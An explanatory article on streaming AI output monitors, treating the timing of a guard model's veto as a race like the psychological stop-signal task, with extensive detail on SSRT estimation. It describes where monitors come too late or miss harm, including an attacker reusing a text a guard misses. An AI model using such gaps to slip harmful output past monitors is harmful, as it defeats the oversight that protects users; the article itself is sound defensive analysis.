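# The race between generation and veto in streaming AI output monitors

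## How a streaming monitor works and where it can be too late

A streaming output monitor is a program that checks what an AI model writes or does while the model is still running, and can stop it. The model keeps generating during the check, so the stop may come after harmful words have appeared on the screen or an email has been sent. Psychologists study a similar race between acting and stopping in people with the stop-signal task, in which a person has to cancel a movement that is already starting.

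### How text reaches the screen

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. At each step, the model takes the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the text. There is no finished answer to inspect until the last step.

Long answers take many such steps, and users would see a blank screen if a service sent nothing until the end. Many services therefore stream their output, sending each piece while the model is still generating the rest. OpenAI's developer guide, *Streaming API responses*, gives the same reason and adds that a program can start processing the beginning of an output before the model has finished it. The guide also warns that partial text is harder to moderate.

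The moderator is usually a guard model, a classifier that judges whether another model's input, output or action breaks a policy. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that most language models in commercial use now have one guard for the user's request and another for the answer. The request alone doesn't show whether the answer will be harmful. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, and several paragraphs into the answer, the model begins to explain how to make the chemical.

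*FreoStream* (2026), one of several recent designs for guards that work during generation, defines the job concisely. After each new token, the guard takes in the request and the text so far and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). Most guards, though, produce a probability, and a separate rule turns it into a decision. The rule used by Lenin and colleagues stops an answer after one very high score or two fairly high ones in a row, and the verdict then stands for the rest of the answer.

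Once the monitor reaches a verdict, other software has to end the generation, or at least stop forwarding its output, and then tell the receiving application what happened. Here, "veto" means both the decision to stop and the steps that carry it out. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a stream that closes with a marker giving refusal as the reason, with the partial text still in the response. The application then has to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, before it can continue. A stop command prevents further tokens from being generated or forwarded, but it doesn't remove text already in the user's browser or stop pieces already crossing the network from arriving.

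### One harmful answer on a timeline

Take the pesticide answer again. Suppose it opens with three paragraphs on symptoms of poisoning and safe handling, all of them legitimate, and then moves on to making the compound. The service shows every token as soon as the model generates it. Five moments matter:

1. Harm onset: the model generates the first harmful token. An opening refusal does not move this moment. If an answer declines and then gives the procedure anyway, Lenin and colleagues place the onset where the procedure begins.
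2. Sufficient evidence: the text so far contains enough for this particular monitor to recognise the harm. The new paragraph may start in a way that would suit a history of the chemical just as well, and the monitor needs some more words to tell.
3. Verdict: the monitor finishes its computation and decides to stop the answer.
4. Cancellation: the order reaches the part of the service that generates or forwards the text.
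5. Last visible token: the final piece that was already on its way appears on the screen.

Evidence delay is the time from harm onset to sufficient evidence. Veto latency is the time from sufficient evidence until the stop takes effect, including queueing, computation, the network and the cancellation itself. Their sum is how late the stop reaches the user, but they have different remedies. Running the guard on a faster chip cannot shorten the wait for words the model has not written yet. A guard that recognises harm from fewer words will still be late if its requests sit in a queue.

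Many guards wait for a chunk of text to accumulate instead of checking every token, as NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes. If the telling words come early in a chunk, the time it takes to fill the rest is veto latency, even though the guard is waiting for more text, because the evidence was already there. A rule that requires two suspicious tokens in a row lengthens the evidence delay instead, because it needs more text before it can fire.

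Evidence delay can also be zero or negative. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a guard to forecast where a text is going. Their example is the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instruction yet but has mostly harmful continuations. Such a guard may have enough evidence to fire before harm onset. It is less clear how often answers contain this kind of early evidence. Lenin and colleagues observe that in typical collections of model answers, nearly every harmful one is harmful from its first token, so the guard has only the request to go on before harm begins.

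In the pesticide example, the service releases text immediately, so everything between harm onset and the last visible token gets out. Kavumba and colleagues call the period before the verdict an exposure window. A service can narrow or close this window with hold time, the time between generating output and releasing it. The first harmful token stays hidden if the hold time is longer than the evidence delay plus the veto latency. The commit point is the moment after which nobody can prevent the output, only delete, reverse or repair it. A veto is in time only if it takes effect before the commit point.

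### Four places to put the check

Services differ mainly in what they let happen before the monitor has finished. The table gives four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the user waits for | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Check after the full answer | The whole answer and the check, if the service withholds the text until then; otherwise nothing | Harm the monitor does not recognise; if the service shows the text first, up to the whole answer |
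| Concurrent monitoring | Nothing extra | Everything the service releases before the stop takes effect |
| Gated release in pieces | Each piece to fill up and pass the check | Harm the monitor does not recognise, and early pieces of a harm that only later pieces reveal |
| Approval before an agent's action | A decision on each action that needs approval | Actions approved by mistake, and actions the approval rule does not cover |

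A monitor that checks the finished answer can use the complete text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that the service must then either make the user wait for the check or show the answer at once and withdraw it later, after any harmful text has leaked.

A concurrent monitor checks output as it is released, so users see violating content unless the monitor vetoes it in time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes one such mode, in which the service sends pieces of the response to the user as soon as they are available, checks them in the background, and blocks the pieces that follow once it finds something inappropriate. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns developers that violating content "may briefly appear" under this arrangement. The appearance is brief only if the application then clears the screen, which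 the monitor cannot do on its own.

Gated release holds back each piece of text until the monitor approves it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a design in which the guard checks each completed sentence while the model keeps writing, and the service releases only sentences that pass. The user then waits for one sentence to be written and checked, rather than the whole answer. A harmful sentence split across two chunks may look harmless in each, so NVIDIA includes the last tokens of one chunk in the check of the next.

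The overlap does not help when the evidence comes much later than the harm. If the opening steps of a dangerous procedure read like ordinary chemistry, they pass the gate and reach the user before a later step reveals the purpose. The gate can withhold only text it has not yet released, so a long delay before the evidence appears can defeat it even when the guard responds instantly.

Approval applies the same idea to agents, which are models that can call programs, known as tools, to send a message, edit a file or cancel an order. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when the model asks for a sensitive action, the software pauses the run and records a request for approval instead of executing the tool. After a person or a policy decides, the run resumes from its saved state. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect, because a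 check on the agent's first input or final output will not cover every call in between.

Some guardrails let an agent start before their check finishes. OpenAI's related guide, *Guardrails*, describes a default setting that checks the user's request while the agent runs. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the check triggers. The setup is concurrent monitoring applied to actions instead of text. Developers who want the check to finish before the agent starts have to choose the blocking setting.

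A system that holds output for a monitor also needs a rule for what happens if the monitor doesn't respond. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that lets the request complete unfiltered, with an error message attached to the result, if the filter is down or can't finish in time. For agents doing security work, OpenAI recommends the opposite, that the system refuse the action when a review times out.

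### What nobody can take back

The commit point depends first on who or what receives the output. A person takes a moment to read text, so deleting a harmful sentence works almost as well as preventing it if no one has yet read it or taken a screenshot. A program can process text as soon as it arrives, and can have saved the output, forwarded it or run it as a command before a person would have noticed anything on the screen. Once an email has reached someone else's server, for example, the sender cannot recall it.

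How late a veto can come and still help also depends on the kind of harm. An insult causes harm within a word or two, but harmful instructions may be of little use until they reach the decisive step. Vetoing instructions well after harm onset can therefore still prevent most of the damage.

Computer scientists met this problem before there were language models to monitor. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, reviews methods for restarting a failed system from a saved earlier state. These methods can restore the system but cannot undo its effects on the outside world. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Engineers call this the output commit problem. They solve it by making sure the system's state can be recovered before they release the output. One of the two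 overheads the survey tracks is the time between issuing an output and releasing it, which is equivalent to hold time in a streaming monitor.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an AI agent's action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A private file edit can meet all three conditions, though restoring the old file may erase a colleague's later additions. A public message fails the third condition as soon as an outsider reads it, even if a backup exists.

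Many ordinary agent actions cannot be literally undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that this is often true of payments, sent messages and deleted files, because the agent does not own the things it has changed. It can then only compensate, for example with a refund or a correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, actions that leave the outside world unchanged and need no rollback. A single time limit for all vetoes would therefore make little sense within one agent's run, let alone across services.

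Deleting text after it has appeared on a user's screen is a remedy, like a refund or a correction. It may well be worth doing, but a service that counts both withdrawn answers and never-shown answers as "blocked" hides a difference that its users would care about.

### False alarms, misses and judging early

Besides acting too late, a monitor can raise a false alarm or miss harm entirely. A false alarm is a veto on output that would have stayed harmless. OpenAI cautions, for instance, that a refusal can set off a moderation flag because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to provide. A miss is a harmful case in which the monitor never issues a veto, however much time it has. A late veto is one where the monitor recognises the harm, but only after the commit point. Kavumba and colleagues accordingly count on-time interventions, late interventions and misses separately when they test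 guards. Holding the output longer can prevent a late veto but not a miss.

A monitor can avoid being late by judging earlier, but the early text is usually less informative than the whole. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an output that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which can continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A monitor that stops the output there will interrupt legitimate chemistry, while one that waits for certainty may let some of the procedure through.

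Extra computing power does not remove this difficulty, and the forecasting approach makes it easy to see why. Kavumba and colleagues define the right score for an unfinished answer as the average harmfulness of its plausible continuations:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} + \text{continuation})\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and $O$ is a judge that gives a completed answer a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that three in ten plausible continuations are fully harmful and the other seven are harmless. Even a perfect forecaster can then only give a score of 0.3. Stopping every answer with this score makes seven vetoes in ten false alarms, while letting them all continue means that three in ten become harmful. The forecaster has to wait for more tokens to distinguish the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

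The user's request can supply some of the missing evidence, but a guard can rely on it too heavily. Lenin and colleagues found that a guard trained on conventional data tended to base its verdict on the request and not the answer, so it responded the same way to a refusal, an educational reply and a harmful one. Such a guard may seem to detect harm early, but its verdict comes early because it doesn't depend on the answer the guard is supposed to check.

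Li and colleagues let the operator choose a point on this trade-off by setting how many harmful-looking tokens must accumulate before the monitor stops the answer. A lower number catches more harmful text, and catches it sooner, but also stops more harmless answers. They also note that guards trained only on complete answers tend to stop harmful ones rather late, because they judge better when they have more of the answer. Training on partial text can reduce that part of the delay, but the guard must still judge without the words that haven't been generated yet.

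The same choice arises for agents, with higher stakes. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing safeguards by when they act, from checks before the agent has planned anything to audits after its actions have taken effect. Early checks can block an action before it does damage. Later checks can examine more of the agent's actual behaviour, but an irreversible effect may already have happened by then.

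## The stop-signal race model in psychology

In the stop-signal task, a person responds as quickly as possible to something on a screen, typically an arrow, by pressing the key on the side the arrow points to. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows, such as a tone or a cross in place of the arrow, and the person has to withhold the key press. The experimenter varies the stop-signal delay (SSD), the time between the arrow and the stop signal. People can usually stop if the signal comes soon after the arrow, but usually can't if they are already about to press the key.

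Psychologists mostly use the task to estimate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), the time a person needs to cancel the response once the stop signal appears. They can't measure it directly, because a successful stop leaves no response to time and a failed stop shows only that stopping took too long. Instead, they infer the SSRT from a model of how going and stopping compete.

*The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) traces the idea of a race back to Vince, who observed in 1948 that people could not stop once the signal came more than 50 milliseconds after the go stimulus. Ollman turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1973, but the model depended on particular distributions of going and stopping times, and the data did not support it. Researchers still use the version in Logan and Cowan's *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984), which works whatever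 shape the two distributions have.

### A race between going and stopping

In Logan and Cowan's model, the arrow starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process. If the stop process finishes first, the person does not press the key. If the go process finishes first, the response escapes. Let $T_{go}$ and $T_{stop}$ be the durations of the two processes, and $t_{SSD}$ the head start that the delay gives to the go process. The response escapes when

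$$T_{go} < t_{SSD} + T_{stop}$$

Both durations vary from trial to trial, so at any given delay there is only some probability of responding:

$$P(\text{respond} \mid t_{SSD}) = \int_0^{\infty} f_{go}(t)\,\big[1 - F_{stop}(t - t_{SSD})\big]\,dt$$

Here $f_{go}(t)$ is the probability density of the go process finishing at time $t$ after the arrow, and $F_{stop}(t - t_{SSD})$ is the probability that the stop process has finished by then. The integral covers every possible go finishing time and weights each by the probability that the stop process is still running. A longer SSD gives the stop process less time to finish by any given moment, so the probability of responding goes up.

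The formula becomes much simpler if stopping always takes the same time:

$$P(\text{respond} \mid t_{SSD}) = \int_0^{t_{SSD} + SSRT} f_{go}(t)\,dt$$

This is the share of go responses that are faster than SSD plus SSRT. Suppose a person needs 230 ms to stop and the signal comes 250 ms after the arrow. The stop process then finishes at 480 ms, so the person fails to stop any response that takes less than 480 ms. Stopping time varies in everyone, but *Stopping eyes and hands*, a study of how people cancel eye and hand movements, notes that estimates that assume a constant time are stable under most circumstances.

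The race model also predicts that responses on failed stop trials will be faster, on average, than ordinary go responses, because only the quick ones finish before the stop process. As the SSD grows, slower responses also finish in time, so the average response time on failed stop trials approaches the average for all go responses.

A plot of the probability of responding against SSD is called an inhibition function, and its position depends on response speed as well as the ability to stop. Someone who takes 100 ms longer to respond to the arrow will fail less often at every intermediate delay, without being any quicker at stopping. More variable go times make the curve flatter, and a longer SSRT moves it to the left. Comparing raw failure rates between, say, patients and healthy volunteers can therefore mislead. To find the source of a difference, Matzke and colleagues describe replotting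 each group's failures against its mean go time minus the SSD. If the curves then coincide, the groups differ only in how fast they respond. If the curves coincide only after a further correction for SSRT, the groups differ in stopping.

A response escapes whenever $T_{go} - T_{stop}$ is smaller than the SSD, so the inhibition function can be read as the cumulative distribution of that difference. The mean of this distribution is the mean go time minus the mean SSRT, which gives researchers one way to calculate the SSRT. If the two processes are independent, the variance of the distribution is the sum of their variances.

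"Independent" covers two separate assumptions. Stochastic independence means that within a trial, the duration of one process gives no clue to the duration of the other. Context independence means that go times have the same distribution whether or not a stop signal appears:

$$P(T_{go} < t \mid \text{no stop signal}) = P(T_{go} < t \mid \text{stop signal})$$

Researchers rely heavily on context independence. They can't observe how long the go process would have taken on a successful stop trial, so they use the times from ordinary go trials instead. Neither assumption rules out that a single factor, such as a harder go task, could slow both processes.

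### Estimating the stopping time

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, by Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), recommends the integration method for researchers who don't want to assume particular distributions. In the guide's example, a person does 200 go trials and fails to stop on 45% of stop trials. The millisecond times below are invented.

1. Sort the 200 go response times from fastest to slowest. Wrong and premature key presses stay in. If the person didn't respond at all on a go trial, that trial gets the longest response time.
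2. Multiply 200 by 0.45, which gives 90.
3. Look up the 90th fastest response. Say it took 480 ms.
4. Subtract the average SSD. If that was 250 ms, the SSRT is 230 ms.

This calculation reverses the constant-SSRT formula. If 45% of responses finish before the stop process, and go times have the same distribution on trials with and without a stop signal, those responses correspond to the fastest 45% of go responses. The slowest of these comes 480 ms after the arrow, which is when the stop process finishes. The stop process started 250 ms after the arrow, so stopping took 230 ms.

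The mean method is easier and was still more popular when the guide was published. It subtracts the average SSD from the average go time. Suppose the average go time in the example is 520 ms, because a few very slow responses pull it up, while the 100th fastest response took 490 ms. The mean method then gives an SSRT of 270 ms, 40 ms longer than the integration method gives for the same person. Of this difference, 10 ms comes from treating the 45% failure rate as 50%, and the other 30 ms comes from the very slow responses.

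Experimenters usually adjust the delay after every stop trial. Matzke and colleagues describe a typical procedure that starts at 250 ms, adds 50 ms after a successful stop and subtracts 50 ms after a failed one. Because the steps are equal, the delay settles around the point where the person fails to stop half the time. That point is the median of the inhibition function, but the mean method's formula needs the mean. If a tail of very slow go responses stretches the curve to the right, the median lies below the mean, so the method subtracts too little and the SSRT comes out too long.

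Tracking the delay this way also requires fewer trials. An earlier simulation study recommended at least 900 go trials for the integration method when the delays are fixed in advance. With tracking, researchers need only a small fraction of that, because most stop trials use delays at which the race is close.

When researchers use fixed delays, the integration method gives shorter SSRTs at longer delays, even though the person's stopping speed may not have changed. The stop process can win at a short delay even when it is fairly slow, but at a long delay it wins only when it is fast. Because the method assumes one constant stopping time, it produces a lower estimate at the long delay. Researchers usually average the estimates across delays. Other methods recover the whole distribution of stopping times, usually by assuming a shape for it. The one general method that needs no such assumption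 requires so many trials that, according to Matzke and colleagues, nobody had used it on real data.

*Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* (van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie, 2022) gives a typical stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) of 175 to 250 ms for healthy young adults, with longer times for children and older people. It also cites a study of more than 12,000 people in which the average was about 365 ms for 18- to 24-year-olds and 411 ms for people over 60. Studies and reviews agree that older adults stop more slowly, but the estimates for young adults differ so much that an SSRT from one version of the task is a poor benchmark for another.

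### When the estimate is usable

Software will calculate an SSRT from almost any data, including data the race model doesn't fit. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to make several checks. The most important is to compare response times on failed stops with those on go trials, separately for each participant and condition. If the failed stops are slower on average, researchers should not calculate an SSRT, because this should not happen in an independent race.

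The guide advises against estimating an individual's SSRT if the person failed to stop on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials. The estimate is also less reliable if the person missed many go responses. Researchers should set their cut-offs for excluding participants before they collect data.

The guide recommends at least 50 stop trials per person for comparisons between groups. In its simulations, 25 trials rarely gave reliable results. Even 50 are enough only when participants miss few go responses and have no long tail of slow ones, and 50 may still be too few to draw conclusions about one individual.

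A group average can hide participants who don't fit the race model. In *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, failed stops were on average 41 ms faster than go responses, as the model predicts, but for about 25 to 30% of the participants in each group they were slower. That experiment used a more complicated task, in which people had to react to some signals and ignore others, so the proportion may be lower in the standard version.

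### Missed signals and waiting

People sometimes respond even when the stop signal and the arrow appear together. Under the race model's assumption that every stop signal starts a stop process, this should almost never happen, because the stop process would have no delay to make up. Psychologists call these cases trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts and the go process runs alone.

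Trigger failures make people look slower at stopping than they are. In the example with 45% failed stops, suppose that the stop process never started on 10% of stop trials. Those trials account for 10 percentage points of the failures. The other 35 points come from the 90% of trials with a real race, so the go process won about 39% of the races. The estimate should therefore use roughly the 78th fastest response instead of the 90th. If that response took 465 ms, the SSRT is 215 ms, and the original estimate of 230 ms was 15 ms too high because it included the effect of inattention.

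The standard integration method cannot detect trigger failures, because a failed stop looks the same whether the stop process was slow or never started. Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding some trials on which the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow, and leaving them out of the SSRT calculation. Alternatively, researchers can fit a model that assumes shapes for the distributions and estimates them together with the trigger failure rate. Van den Wildenberg and colleagues report that paying people for good performance makes trigger failures rarer, which fits the idea that these failures are partly lapses of attention.

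People can also stop more often by delaying their responses, even though this doesn't make the stop process any faster. Lappin and Eriksen observed this in 1966, when their participants kept their failure rate constant as the stop-signal delays grew by slowing their responses. Tracking removes this advantage because the delay grows as the person slows down. But if a person gets slower over the course of the experiment, the mean method still overestimates the SSRT and the integration method underestimates it. Calculating the SSRT for shorter blocks of trials removes the bias from the integration method.

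The guide's other remedies are meant to keep people from waiting at all. Stop signals should appear on only about a quarter of trials and after a wide range of delays, so that participants can't predict them. The experimenter should tell participants not to wait and show them their average response time between blocks.

Van den Wildenberg and colleagues distinguish slowing down from another way to prepare, getting the stop process ready, like a driver who keeps up speed towards a traffic light but is poised to brake. Several experiments have found shorter SSRTs when people expect more stop signals, but one that varied the probability of a stop signal from trial to trial, and told people the probability, found no difference.

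### When stopping takes thought

The standard task has one stop signal, which always means stop. Many situations outside the laboratory are less clear, and the go and stop processes seem to become less independent when a person has to work out whether to stop. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, tested this in four experiments with 192 people. The participants judged digits or letters, and on a quarter of trials a coloured shape or a chequerboard appeared to one side. If it was the currently valid signal, they had to cancel their response and report its position instead; otherwise, they had to ignore it.

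For half the participants, the valid signal stayed the same. Their failed stops were 43 ms faster than their ordinary go responses, as the race model predicts. For the other half, the valid signal changed every four trials or every trial, and failed stops were 7 ms slower than go responses. Verbruggen and Logan did not calculate an SSRT because the data failed the check needed to justify one.

Seeing an irrelevant signal also delayed correct go responses, by 93 ms in the group with a constant rule and by 130 ms in the group with a changing rule. Even the fastest responses were slower, including some made only 150 to 200 ms after the signal, so the interference began well before the stop process could have finished.

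Verbruggen and Logan's explanation is that deciding what the signal means uses some of the same limited mental capacity as deciding which key to press. The harder the signal is to interpret, the longer that takes and the more it delays the go process. In the ordinary task, interpreting the signal is so easy that stopping resembles a prepared reflex and takes little capacity from the go process. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop-Signal Task* (2026) found a similar pattern when the go decision was the hard one. When the numerical problem was more difficult, more participants had failed stops that were slower than their go responses.

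### Violations at short delays

Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, argue that the problem extends well beyond complicated tasks. They analysed 860,568 trials from 675 people, in 14 datasets with 25 experimental conditions. The stop signals were tones in some conditions and visual in others, and the responses included eye movements as well as key presses.

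Their test compares each failed stop with the go trial just before it, which cancels out any gradual slowing during the session. In an independent race, failed stops should be fastest relative to go responses when the SSD is short, because only the quickest responses can then finish before the stop process. Bissett and colleagues found instead that at delays below 200 ms, failed stops were on average slower than the preceding go responses. Trigger failures cannot explain this, since a go process that runs alone should take no longer than usual. Something about the early stop signal seems to slow the go process without stopping it.

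The evidence for a violation at short delays is stronger in the pooled data than in any one experiment. Short delays are fairly rare in some datasets, and failed stops at those delays are rarer still. Only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a statistically significant violation at any short delay when analysed alone. To get more data at short delays, the researchers ran two experiments with fixed delays and 24 people each. In one, with delays from 100 to 500 ms, the violation at 100 ms was not significant. In the other, with eleven delays from 0 to 500 ms, failed stops were slower than go responses at 0, 50 and 100 ms, but significantly so only at 0. When the researchers analysed all the conditions together, the violation at short delays was significant, even without the conditions in which people had to tell stop signals from irrelevant ones.

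Short delays are too common to ignore. In the conditions that used tracking, 53% of stop trials had a delay of 200 ms or less. Excluding delays under 200 ms significantly shortened the estimated SSRT in 24 of the 25 conditions. Part of that drop could occur even without violations, because the integration method gives lower estimates at longer delays. One reanalysis also changed the original study's conclusion, which is a stronger sign that the violations matter. In that study, an online experiment, people seemed to stop faster when 40% of trials had a stop signal than when 20% did, but only those whose delays were mostly short showed the effect.

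Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation. One is specific to short delays, when the arrow and the stop signal may blur together or compete for attention. If so, researchers could discard the trials with short delays, though they would lose a lot of data. The other is that the stop process may sometimes be weak whatever the delay, so that it slows the response without cancelling it. This slowing would be visible only at short delays, because an early signal gives the stop process longer to act. In that case, discarding trials would not help, and researchers would need a new model to estimate SSRT at all. The paper's simulations can produce the observed pattern under either explanation, though with hand-picked settings.

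*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023), by contrast, ran four checks of context independence, including the one from Bissett and colleagues, and found no evidence against it in its sample. It also found that people stop faster when stop signals are frequent, the effect that had disappeared in the reanalysis. The paper suggests that its go task may account for the difference, because participants pressed the arrow key that matched the arrow on the screen, whereas earlier experiments often made participants remember which shapes went with which key.

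The dispute also affects a very large dataset from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a long-running brain-imaging project that recruited children aged nine or ten and includes a stop-signal task. In *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, Bissett, Hagen and colleagues argue that flaws in the task's design significantly compromise its value. In *Cognitive process modeling of context independence violations*, Weigard, Matzke and colleagues analyze the same data with a model of the processes behind violations of context independence, instead of making the standard assumption that there are none.

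### Races between dependent processes

Bissett and colleagues interpret slow failed stops as a failure of context independence, in which the stop signal changes the go process. Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, show that this doesn't follow. Failed stops could be slow even if go times had exactly the same distribution with and without a stop signal, as long as the durations of going and stopping were correlated.

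Failed stops can be slower than the average go response even when the stop signal has no effect on the go process. Suppose that a person is alert on half of all trials and distracted on the other half. When alert, the person needs 400 ms to respond and 250 ms to stop. When distracted, the person needs 500 ms to respond and 450 ms to stop. The average go time is 450 ms. With a stop-signal delay (SSD) of 100 ms, the stop process finishes at 350 ms on alert trials, in time to prevent the response. On distracted trials it finishes at 550 ms, too late. All the failed stops therefore take 500 ms, 50 ms longer than the average go response. With an SSD of 200 ms, the stop process is too late on both kinds of trial, so failed stops also average 450 ms and the difference disappears.

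Colonius and colleagues use a more general tool, the copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. It lets a researcher choose how strongly going and stopping depend on each other without changing how long either takes overall. Failed stops are slower than go responses for only some combinations of dependence and distribution. The paper is a proof of concept and does not fit such a model to data.

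In 2018, Colonius and Diederich proposed a model with perfect negative dependence, in which the slowest go processes always race the fastest stop processes. Slow responses are therefore the easiest to stop, and only fast ones escape, so the model cannot produce the slow failed stops that Bissett and colleagues found. The invented example can produce them because its dependence is positive, meaning that on a bad trial the person is slow both to respond and to stop.

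Which assumption fails matters in practice. If the stop signal changes the go process, go trials can't stand in for stop trials, and neither standard way of calculating the SSRT is justified. If going and stopping are only correlated, one of the formulas still works. The mean of $T_{go} - T_{stop}$ is the difference between the two means regardless of how the processes depend on each other, so a researcher who has measured the whole inhibition function can still recover the mean SSRT. But slow failed stops alone don't reveal which assumption failed, as Colonius and colleagues point out. The outcome of each race shows only which process won, and many combinations of stopping times and dependence would produce the same results.

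### The point of no return

The race described so far ends with the key press, but a movement may become unstoppable slightly earlier. *Looking before you leap* divides a response into a part that a person can still stop and a final, ballistic part that runs to completion once it has begun. To prevent the response, the stop process has to finish before the point of no return between the two parts.

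If the ballistic part lasts for a time $b$, a response escapes when $T_{go} - b < t_{SSD} + T_{stop}$. A researcher who calculates the SSRT from key presses therefore gets $T_{stop} + b$, which includes the time during which the response can no longer be stopped. Matzke and colleagues leave $b$ out of their equations because experiments suggest that the ballistic part is very short and comes only at the end.

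People can interrupt a movement surprisingly late. De Jong, Coles and colleagues (*In search of the point of no return*, 1990) found evidence that the brain can stop a movement in two ways, by cutting off its preparation or by blocking the command on its way to the muscles. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) measured the force people applied to sensors before they moved. On some trials where people successfully stopped, the force had already begun to drop, so the movement was under way when they halted it. The movement went ahead only if the force fell below a certain threshold.

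In all these experiments, people stop a response to something on a screen. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) wanted to know whether people can also veto a movement they have started of their own accord. About a second or more before such a movement, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow change in brain activity called the readiness potential. It begins before people report having decided to move, and some researchers have wondered whether the movement is inevitable from then on.

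The review *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people sat facing a light, with a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light had turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used the brain recordings from this stage to train a program to predict when the person was about to move, and the computer then turned the light red based on its predictions. Sensors on the calf recorded when the muscles became active.

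People won about two trials in three while the red lights were random, but only about one in three once the computer used its predictions. In roughly 20% of trials they pressed the button despite the red light, and in another 15% they started to move but stopped before pressing it. On the remaining trials, the light turned red and they made no visible movement. A separate brain signal of movement preparation appeared in some of these trials, so at least some were movements that the person had cancelled before they began. The others could have been false alarms by the computer.

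People hardly ever moved when the light turned red more than 200 ms before their muscles would have become active. The researchers compared this with trials on which the computer secretly recorded its prediction and left the light green. On many of those trials, the computer predicted the movement more than 200 ms in advance, and the person then moved. People evidently cancelled such movements when the light turned red at the same stage. The readiness potential had begun long before then, so it did not commit them to moving.

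Schultze-Kraft and colleagues put the point of no return at about 200 ms before movement onset. They counted back to when the light changed, so the 200 ms includes the time a person needs to see the light and react, and its start is not quite the same as the start of a ballistic part. A typical SSRT is about that long, so the result is compatible with a movement that the person could have stopped almost until it began, had the stop process started earlier. The result also concerns only the start of the movement, since people often managed to halt their foot before it pressed the button.

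Other methods give somewhat different times. *Probing for Intentions* cites an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett in which people who were about to move tried to hold back when they heard or saw a probe, but could no longer do so if it came within about 130 ms of the action. In the duel, too, movements changed gradually from ones people could abort to ones they could not. The researchers expect the point of no return to differ from trial to trial, and think it may be impossible to tell on any single trial whether it has passed.

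## Applying the race model to AI monitors

A streaming monitor, like a person in the stop-signal task, has to finish in time to stop something already under way. No published work appears to apply stop-signal methods to guard models, so the mapping below is new, and nobody has tested it on a real service. Some existing work comes close. Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many extra tokens a user receives while a guard computes. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) counts the harmful frames a viewer sees before a monitor stops a video. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies how soon a detector can detect the start of a hallucination.

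### The mapping, term by term

| Stop-signal task | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|
| The arrow appears | Harm onset |
| Go process, ending in a key press | Generation and release, ending at the commit point |
| Stop-signal delay (SSD) | Evidence delay |
| Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) | Veto latency |
| Trigger failure | Miss |
| Slowing down in case a stop signal comes | Hold time |

The evidence delay gives the generator a head start, as the stop-signal delay (SSD) does for the go process. The experimenter chooses the SSD, but the evidence delay depends on both the text and the guard, since two guards can need to read different amounts of the same answer. With a forecasting guard, the delay can even be negative, as though the stop signal had come before the go signal.

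The boundary between delay and reaction time also differs between people and guards. The SSRT includes the time a person takes to notice the stop signal, so Verbruggen and colleagues advise experimenters to use one that is easy to detect. A harmful answer contains no such signal. The guard has to detect harm from the words themselves, and time spent waiting for more words counts as evidence delay, not veto latency. A guard with a veto latency of 150 ms is therefore not necessarily faster at stopping than a person with an SSRT of 230 ms.

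Trigger failures seem to be partly lapses of attention, so a person who fails to react to one stop signal may well react to the next. But a guard that misses a text will usually miss it again, so an attacker who finds such a text can raise the miss rate by reusing it.

### The probability of a leak

Let $C$ be the time from harm onset to the commit point, $D$ the evidence delay and $V$ the veto latency. If the monitor misses the harm, the output leaks however fast the hardware is. If the monitor recognises the harm, the output leaks only when the commit point comes before the evidence delay and the veto latency have both passed. Under concurrent monitoring, the probability of a leak is therefore

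$$P(\text{leak}) = p_{\text{miss}} + (1 - p_{\text{miss}})\,P(C < D + V \mid \text{detected})$$

The last factor is the race from the stop-signal task, with $D$ in place of the SSD and $V$ in place of the stopping time.

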